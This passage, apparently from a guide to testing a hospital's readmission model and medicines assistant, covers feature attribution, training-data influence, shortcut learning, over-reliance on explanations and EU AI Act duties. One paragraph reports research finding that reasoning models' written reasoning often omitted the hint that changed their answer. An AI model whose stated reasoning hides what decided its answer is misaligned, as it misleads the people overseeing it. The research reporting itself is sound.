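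The explanation depends on what the patient is compared with. The 12% starting risk is the average prediction for all patients. If the hospital instead compares the man with someone who has also had an emergency admission, the starting risk is 20% and the explanation attributes all 20 points of the increase to the kidney result. Neither answer is wrong, but a chart that doesn't state the comparison is hard to interpret.

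An explanation also depends on how the software fills in a feature that it treats as unknown. Suppose 10% of patients have heart failure, and ward 7B holds all of them and nobody else. The model uses only the ward, predicting 30% for 7B and 10% elsewhere. One version of SHAP fills in the unknown feature from randomly chosen patients. For a heart-failure patient, it gives the ward 18 points and the diagnosis none, which correctly describes the model. Another version fills it in from patients who share the known feature. Knowing the diagnosis then reveals the ward, so each gets 9 points, although the model never uses the diagnosis. However, the first version tests the model on heart-failure patients on other wards, who don't exist in the archive, and a more complicated model might behave oddly on such records. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two versions always agree only if the features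 are independent.

### Crediting the training records

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions, a method called leave-one-out. Doing this for every record in the archive would take 10,000 retrainings, or several times that if the result varies with the random seed.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how a prediction would change if one record counted very slightly more:

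influence = −(slope of the prediction) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the record's loss)

The slopes show how the prediction and the record's loss change as the model's internal numbers change. H describes how sharply the total loss curves, and so how strongly the other records limit changes in those numbers.

Suppose a model predicts the average readmission rate of ten patients, two of whom came back, so it predicts 20%. Removing one of those two leaves one in nine, or 11.1%. The influence function estimates a fall of 8 percentage points, to 12%. The estimate is slightly off because the method calculates the effect of a tiny change and assumes that larger changes have proportional effects. It also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, which is often untrue of neural networks. H has a row and a column for every internal number, so for a network with a million of them, it has a trillion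 entries, which must be either computed or approximated.

Data Shapley uses the Shapley value to divide a model's test score among its training records. It can find harm that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the archive contains two copies of a falsely labelled record, and either copy alone lowers the test score from 80 to 76. Leave-one-out gives both copies a value of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place and the score stays at 76. Data Shapley splits the 4-point loss equally, giving each copy a value of −2.

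This requires many more retrainings, even if the software samples only some of the possible orders. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes a way to estimate these values for language models without fine-tuning again for every subset. After the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, checking the lowest-valued examples first was an effective way to find the flipped labels. But if the test labels come from the hospital's archive, the false labels across the river can get positive values, because the test set contains the same errors.

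These methods often rank records differently, partly because some are less precise and partly because they measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier of clothing pictures for which they could calculate the effects accurately. They ranked records by the effect of taking one small training step on each record, then by the effect of giving each record slightly more weight and training to the end again. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Rankings also changed when they measured the model's raw score for an answer instead of its loss. The hospital therefore has to decide exactly what it wants to know before it chooses a method.

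### X-ray models that recognised the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar models to find out what such models learn, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

The researchers assembled their data the way earlier teams had. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the label perfectly, whether or not it had anything to do with the disease.

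The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. This drop was the first sign of a shortcut. The researchers then tested other explanations. Simpler models did no better. The drop also persisted when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in what the labels meant were unlikely to be the cause.

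Next, they used saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that shows which parts of an image most affected the prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

The researchers checked this by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63, dividing them by about 280. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to come from the editing itself. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

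The Spanish images had revealed a problem, the maps suggested its cause, and the swaps showed that this cause affected predictions. Even so, testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts that work in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from images at both sets of hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the test. The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, but this is an inference because they could not separate out every shortcut.

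A team can also look for shortcuts in the data before training the main model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each test whether one suspected shortcut can separate positive from negative X-rays. In the paper's tests, sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. The hospital could similarly check how well the ward code alone predicts readmission. A strong result wouldn't prove that the model uses the code, but it would be a good reason to check.

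### Attributions that mislead

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on the model by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erased what the network had learned, so its maps should have changed. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps as before. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

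The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some of the resulting maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture, even though the labels were unrelated to it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the randomisation test depends on the task. In pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method may therefore work on some tasks even if it fails the original test, and passing doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the randomisation test, but only alongside other evidence.

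Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in three sets of pictures. In one, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. They then confirmed that adding the tag to other X-rays made the model choose that age group.

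When the researchers knew about the tag and tested tagged images, the maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Maps from models without the shortcut scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and two random pictures would score close to zero. The maps worked much less well for a blurred background, which has no obvious outline, than for the tag.

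Images without the tag gave users little evidence for judging the model. In a study of 200 people, participants who received no warning about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts. It bases this on how much explanations differ between models with a shortcut and models without one. But the hospital usually has no sound model to compare with the suspect one.

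Some attributions also change sharply after a tiny change in the input. Suppose a model calculates one risk from age and another from the kidney result, then predicts whichever is higher. If the risks are 40.1% and 40.0%, a method based on gradients gives all the credit to age. If the kidney risk rises to 40.2%, all the credit moves to the kidney result, even though the prediction rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Shapley values measured from a starting risk of zero would split the credit almost equally both times. Sarpong and Commey also cite attacks that can produce almost any attribution map while hardly changing the prediction.

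Comparing several explanation methods may be inconclusive, because the methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### How poor data affect attributions

When several columns contain the same information, a model can use any of them, so the importance attributed to each may change while accuracy stays the same. Hu and Ghelichi ran TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, on artificial data with two useful columns. After they added eight columns derived from those two, one of the originals fell out of the top two in the SHAP ranking, but the model predicted as well as before. A hospital that deleted low-ranked columns might discard an original measurement and keep a less reliable substitute.

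Irrelevant columns also make attributions less stable. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) retrained networks on biological data and found that SHAP rankings varied between runs, with some molecules moving from near the top to near the bottom. Adding noise features made the rankings less consistent. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random numbers to several data sets. SHAP attributed substantially more of the prediction to these columns in cases for which the model had little relevant training data. Explanations may therefore be least reliable for unusual patients, whose predictions staff most want to understand.

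The hospital can add a few columns of random values and retrain the model several times. If a real column gets no more credit than the random ones, or its rank changes with every run, the hospital shouldn't draw conclusions from that column's credit. It can also add up the credit for groups of related columns, such as the ward and the diagnosis.

None of this will reveal label errors that follow a pattern, such as those across the river, because the model will learn them in every run. Staff could easily mistake the resulting attributions for facts about the patients.

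### Explaining a language model's answer

When the hospital's medicines assistant gives an outdated warning, the simplest way to look for the source is to search the training text for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace to do this for OLMo, a family of open models. Within seconds, it finds passages of an answer that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens used to train the models. Most developers don't publish their training text, so a hospital could not do this for most commercial models. A match shows only that the model could have learned the warning from that text, and the search misses pages that word it differently.

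Testers can use influence functions to look for training text that affected an output, even if it doesn't match the output exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by approximating the Hessian and searching only part of the training text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages found by their influence method had more effect on the model's predictions. A tester looking for pages to correct may need both methods.

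Li, Zhao and colleagues found that, for language models too, the results depend on how the tester measures the behaviour. The usual measure, the loss on the whole answer, can favour training examples with similar wording. Measuring how strongly the model prefers the false warning to the current advice may identify more relevant examples.

A model's own account of its reasoning is easy to get but may leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so the percentages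 may not apply to current ones, but testers can run the same experiment on any model that shows its reasoning.

A model's reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, it helped reveal that GPT-5.2 had seen a solution in training. But a model may have seen the answer even if its reasoning contains no sign of it.

### Testing an explanation

The hospital should treat an explanation as a hypothesis, work out what else would be true if it were correct, and check.

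Suppose SHAP attributes much of the predicted risk for heart-failure patients to the ward code. The hospital can change "7B" to another ward's code in 40 of these patients' records, as in the label-free tests described earlier. If their average predicted risk falls from 30% to 16%, the model depends on the code. If it barely changes, either the explanation is wrong or the model is inferring the ward from another column. As a control, the hospital should also make similar changes that shouldn't affect predictions, such as swapping the codes of two similar wards.

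The edited records are unlike any in the archive, so the hospital should also retrain the model without the ward code. If the new model does equally well on the reference labels, other columns supply the same information and the hospital can safely drop the code. If it does worse, the code may contain useful information, such as how ill the patients are, and the hospital should look for a more direct measure of it.

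Sometimes the simplest test is to leave out the cases that contain the suspected shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of models that detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this with a chest drain, so a model can learn to recognise the drain instead. Performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. This supports the hypothesis that the models relied on drains but doesn't prove it, since the untreated cases may also be milder and harder to detect. A stronger test would compare cases of similar severity with and without drains.

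Testing a hypothesis about training data requires retraining the model. Suppose influence functions link a low predicted risk for a patient across the river to her neighbours' "not readmitted" labels, and the other hospital's admissions confirm that sixty of those labels are false. The hospital could delete the sixty records or correct them before retraining. The archive contains 1,000 patients from across the river, and forty of them (4%) are labelled "readmitted". Deleting the false records leaves forty out of 940, which raises the recorded readmission rate only to 4.3%. Correcting them raises it to 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. A hospital that tried only deletion would wrongly conclude that the false labels had done little harm.

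It should train both the original and corrected versions with several seeds and compare them on reference labels. It should also correct any errors it finds in a random sample of records from elsewhere, to check that the improvement for patients across the river comes from correcting those sixty labels.

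## Checking whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

The hospital's data team uses explanations to look for faults, while a nurse on the ward uses them to decide whether to act on a prediction. Her screen shows a patient's predicted risk and the features behind it. The explanation may make her more willing to accept any prediction, although designers often hope it will help her notice when the model is wrong. That willingness is dangerous if the model learned from false labels.

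### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will help, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output or acting on it. A nurse may rely on a model she distrusts because she has no time to assess the patient herself. Warranted reliance, which researchers usually call appropriate reliance, means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure warranted reliance. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. To measure reliance, they count how often people agree with the AI, or how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. Neither count takes account of whether the AI was right. Warranted reliance needs two figures that do:

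- over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept
- under-reliance, the share of right outputs that people reject

Agreement may also be a coincidence, because the nurse might have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore answered first, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Researchers could then count how often people who were wrong at first switched to a right AI answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), higher trust was associated with more switching to right answers but less success in resisting wrong ones.

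Healthcare researchers have measured trust far more often than reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance, though 23 measured task performance. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. A hospital can't infer from that correlation whether its nurses will make better decisions. A study can measure both trust and reliance, since asking people to rate their trust seems to change their behaviour very little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance was 35% among people who rated their trust and 37% among people who didn't.

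### How acceptance can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose nurses review 100 predictions, of which 80 are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| All outputs accepted | 68 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 20% |

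The nurses accept 12 more outputs but make four fewer correct decisions. The second figure holds only if rejecting a wrong output always leads to a correct decision and rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong one. That is true when there are only two possible answers, as with readmission, but not when a nurse chooses among several treatments.

Nurses who accepted every output would have made 80 correct decisions, more than either group made. A study should therefore also report how well the model performs alone and how well people perform without it.

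The same behaviour could improve decisions if the model were more accurate. The explanations raised acceptance of right outputs from 75% to 80%, and of wrong outputs from 40% to 80%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, those rates would give 77 correct decisions per 100 with explanations and 74 without. At these rates, explanations improve decisions only if the model is right more than about 89% of the time. Explanations that worked well with one model could therefore do harm with another trained on worse data.

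The hospital has to score such a study against reference labels, because a nurse who overrode a falsely low risk estimate would count as wrong under the archive's labels.

### Average effects

Many early experiments that seemed to show explanations help used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score.

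Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the test question.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks, which were beer reviews, book reviews and law questions. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but more accurate on book reviews. The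 researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

Later evidence points to a small average benefit at best. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants who had an AI's help with or without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about one point. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, where it could have been chance. Effects did not differ significantly between explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar cases or showed what would change the prediction.

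In a larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But this comparison includes the benefit of the AI's answers, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped people trust the right ones. Persuading people to follow an AI that was better than they were would produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

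Some of the medical evidence has the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included explanations, but that result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An average effect close to zero may hide cases where explanations help a lot. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may do neither.

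In an experiment with mazes, participants had to say which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in large ones. A small maze is easy to solve without help. In a large one, following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much less work than finding the way out.

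Further experiments changed how hard the path was to check and how much participants were paid. Participants who got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it highlighted. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance.

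These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but the researchers had designed the explanations to expose every error. A SHAP chart doesn't do that. If it attributes a high risk to a recent emergency admission, the nurse can check the patient's notes to see whether there was one. This could reveal a typing error in the record, but not whether the model gives emergency admissions the right weight.

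Checking the facts wouldn't expose the model's error about patients across the river either. A nurse who knows that these patients often go to the other hospital might question why their address lowers the predicted risk, but someone without that knowledge probably wouldn't. The hospital should therefore test explanations on its own nurses, especially since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise.

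### Explanations that persuade

Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect on 308 people. Participants answered two-choice factual questions after seeing a language model's reply, which was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

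| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers is small enough that it could be due to chance on its own. The participants' ratings are clearer evidence of persuasion. When a reply had an explanation but no sources, they rated its justification 5.5 out of 7 on average, whether the answer was right or wrong. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

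The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is probably why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer. The percentages therefore don't measure how often people accept errors in ordinary use.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers that came with such explanations, much as they did when a path crossed a wall. But if the hospital's medicines assistant has learned an outdated drug warning, its explanation of the warning can contain no contradiction for people to notice.

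The maze experiments offer some evidence that explanations don't always persuade people. Written directions were hard to check, yet people who saw them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. This may be partly because the researchers tried to keep trust from influencing the results, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", and because a list of directions sounds less authoritative than a well-written paragraph. The most likely interpretation of both studies is that an explanation helps when it makes errors easy to see, and that a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept an answer when errors remain hard to see.

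### Confidence, sources and warnings about the data

Showing the model's confidence is simpler than explaining its answer, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments it worked about as well. But a confidence score can't help the nurse catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, as it does across the river.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources did better than explanations, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77%, close to the level when participants saw neither. Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases, but 45 of them wrote that they had gone against the model when its sources contradicted it. The links mostly led to accurate pages, whereas a medicines assistant that links to an old leaflet might make its error more convincing.

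Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which this led people to accept fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could have chosen the wrong design.

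The hospital could also tell nurses what is wrong with the training data. A brief literature search found no experiment that gave some users such a warning, withheld it from others, and compared how many right and wrong outputs each group accepted. Related studies suggest that the effect could go either way:

- In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (2021), people felt more comfortable with simulated driving systems when they had labelled the training data precisely. This suggests that ordinary users understand that labels matter.
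- *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an experiment with a simulated aid for spotting soldiers, in which people relied on the aid more when they knew the reasons for its errors.
- *To Err Is AI!* (2024) cautions that showing people a system's weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little.

A vague warning could easily make nurses' decisions worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model is right for 95% of the 900 who live nearby and 60% of the 100 across the river, so nurses who accept every prediction make 915 correct decisions. If a notice that "the training data contain errors" leads them to reject 100 predictions at random, they make only about 832, because most of the predictions they reject are right.

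It would be more useful to warn nurses that the archive omits readmissions to the other hospital, so predicted risks for patients across the river are probably too low. But if nurses reversed all 100 of those predictions, they would make only 895 correct decisions. If they assessed the 100 patients themselves and were right about 75, the total would be 930. The warning helps only if nurses are right about those patients more often than the model is.

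To find out, the hospital could show the warning to a randomly chosen half of its nurses and test both groups on the same past cases, whose outcomes staff have confirmed by phone. About 100 judgements of wrong predictions from each group would give it a good chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40%. It would need more judgements if only a few nurses took part, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Adding wrong predictions would shorten the study, but too many could make the nurses more suspicious than they would be on the ward.

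## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The hospital now has dozens of test results and still has to decide whether to use the model. It should first write down the claim that the results have to support. The claim must specify the task, the population, the conditions of use and the error that the hospital will tolerate, all of which are missing from a claim like "The model is 89% accurate."

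In the use described earlier, the model would clear some patients of follow-up and leave the rest to a nurse. The claim could then be that at most 5% of the patients it clears will return to any hospital within 30 days. This claim would cover adults discharged from the main site with records about as complete as the archive's, and the 5% limit should hold separately for patients on each side of the river.

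### Setting the limit before the test

The 5% limit should depend on how serious each kind of error is. If the hospital would rather carry out 20 reviews than miss one patient who comes back, a review is worthwhile whenever a patient's risk is above one in 20. The average error can be below 5% even when some patients' risk is well above it. In the earlier example, clearing the middle-risk group too kept the average error at 4.3%, but 24% of that group came back, so by this rule a nurse should review all of them.

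The hospital should also find out how often patients currently come back after nurses clear them. If 3% of similar patients return, a model that meets a 5% limit could still make care worse.

Evaluators should set the limit, the groups and the number of cases before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a limit that the model happens to meet.

### What 300 clean results prove

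For rare but serious failures, the hospital needs to know how many tests are enough. Suppose it will reject its medicines assistant if 1% or more of the answers could seriously harm a patient. A pharmacist checks 300 answers to randomly chosen questions and finds no dangerous ones. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the rate were 1%, the chance of getting only clean results would be 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be smaller. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When every result is clean, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean results.

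A test that allows no failures will often reject a good system. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail this test 78% of the time. The hospital can allow a few failures if it checks more answers. Each row below supports the same 1% limit.

| Dangerous answers allowed | Answers to check | Chance that an assistant with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
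| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The hospital has to choose a row before testing begins. If it starts with the first row and switches to the second after finding one dangerous answer, an assistant that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time has nearly an 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Testing many versions increases the risk further. If a supplier tries ten versions with the same 1% rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gives no dangerous answers in 300 questions.

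The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist recognises every dangerous answer. If she misses 40% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7% (1% / 0.6). If she can't decide about five of the 300, counting them as failures is the cautious choice and raises the 1% limit to 3.5%. For the readmission model, the archive's labels record only 40% of relapses across the river, so 300 cleared patients there with no recorded readmission would support a limit of 2.5%. That limit assumes that relapses the model misses are at least as likely to be recorded as those it catches. If none of the missed relapses are recorded, the test supports no limit.

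The claim is also weaker if the test questions don't represent what patients ask. Suppose one patient question in ten is about a child's dose, but none of the 300 test questions is. The assistant could pass even if it got every child's dose dangerously wrong, and its overall rate of dangerous errors could be nearly 11%. If the test includes 30 such questions and the assistant makes no dangerous errors on them, that shows only that its rate for children is below 9.5%. The limit on the overall rate is also 9.5% if the 300 questions are 30 questions worded ten ways each and the assistant treats all ten wordings alike.

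### A verdict on the readmission model

The hospital can set out its evidence beside each part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Task: predict a return to any hospital within 30 days | Staff confirmed the outcomes of 400 patients | Whether patients who died at home had needed follow-up |
| Population: adults discharged from the main site | The 400 are a random sample of the archive | Patients at the rural clinic |
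| Conditions: records about as complete as the archive's | Scores with blank fields and with the wrong laboratory units | Patients discharged since home visits began |
| Tolerated error: 5% of cleared patients on each side of the river | Three returns among 300 cleared patients, all from across the river | Smaller groups, such as patients with rare diagnoses |

With three returns in 300, the upper limit on the error rate is 2.6% at 95% confidence, well under 5%. For the 260 who live nearby, none of whom came back, the limit is 1.1%. But all three returns were among the 40 from across the river, an error rate of 7.5%. The true rate for that group could be as high as 18%, so the results do not support the claim for them.

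The hospital has four options: use the model without restrictions, use it with human review of every prediction, restrict it to some patients, or reject it. The first is ruled out because part of the claim has failed. Human review of every prediction would save the nurses no work, and nobody has shown that they would notice these errors, which the model makes with high confidence. Rejection would be right if the hospital couldn't identify the affected patients in advance. It can identify them by the address in their records, so it can restrict the model to other patients.

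The hospital should therefore restrict the model's use. The model may clear low-risk patients who live nearby, but a nurse should review everyone from across the river. This raises the number of reviews from 100 to 140 for every 400 patients. The rural clinic should not use the model until the hospital has tested it there.

The hospital should also write down what would make it reconsider the decision, such as a new version of the software or a monitoring result above 5%. It should immediately check patients discharged since the home visits began. The visits should reduce readmissions, so the old limit probably still holds, but that is a guess until someone collects the outcomes.

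### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices. *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers (the companies or bodies that develop a system or put it on the market) to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. Providers choose these thresholds themselves, before testing.

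The provisions on data are similar. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The summary above the text leaves out "to the best extent possible", but it isn't legally binding. Providers must also examine where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. A hospital that did this properly would have to state that its label records only returns to its own wards. Article 10 doesn't give an error rate above which data are unacceptable.

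The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must declare a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must deal with feedback loops and data poisoning where these apply. Article 15 doesn't specify whether the labels used to measure accuracy have to be true, so a provider could declare a figure that counts repeating the archive's mistakes as correct. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

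Checklists don't establish whether the evidence is enough. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists evidence of compliance as yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness reports. A provider can answer yes to both even if the results are poor.

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly,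 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse evidence of how a system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. White & Case points out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the delay covers only Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, have a separate duty to monitor it, which is in Chapter III and starts on the later dates.

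### International standards and the NIST framework

Two series of technical standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC cover data quality and the robustness of neural networks, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers both subjects more broadly. All three are voluntary, and they also leave the user to set the pass mark.

| Document | Publication | What it covers | What the user must decide |
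|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Parts 1 to 4 in 2024, part 5 in 2025 | Terms, measures, management and governance of data quality | The acceptable value of each measure |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 in 2021, part 2 in 2023 | Ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Which changes the network must withstand, and how much loss is tolerable |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0 in 2023 | How to govern, map, measure and manage risks | How much risk to tolerate |

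The second part of ISO/IEC 24029 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output won't change for any input within a stated range. The hospital could use one to show that no kidney result within 5% of a patient's recorded value would change her prediction. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of random tests, but it doesn't show that the prediction is true.

Under the AI Act, a company that follows harmonised European standards is legally presumed to comply. Following an ISO standard doesn't by itself give a company that presumption, and many of the harmonised standards are still in development.

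The AI Act, the NIST framework and similar documents leave out numerical limits for good reason, since an error rate that is tolerable for recommending films would be reckless for drug doses. But Yalta and Yalta argue that these documents also give institutions little guidance on how to choose and justify their data. The hospital therefore has to set its own limit and justify it.

### What practitioners report

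The best available evidence on how European teams handle these duties is a survey by Wang and colleagues. They began recruiting in November 2024 and analysed complete answers from 185 people in 24 EU countries who worked on machine-learning products, in roles from labelling to management.

| Respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | 66% |
| Matching the data to the project's goals | 54% |
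| Verifying accuracy and reliability | 50% |
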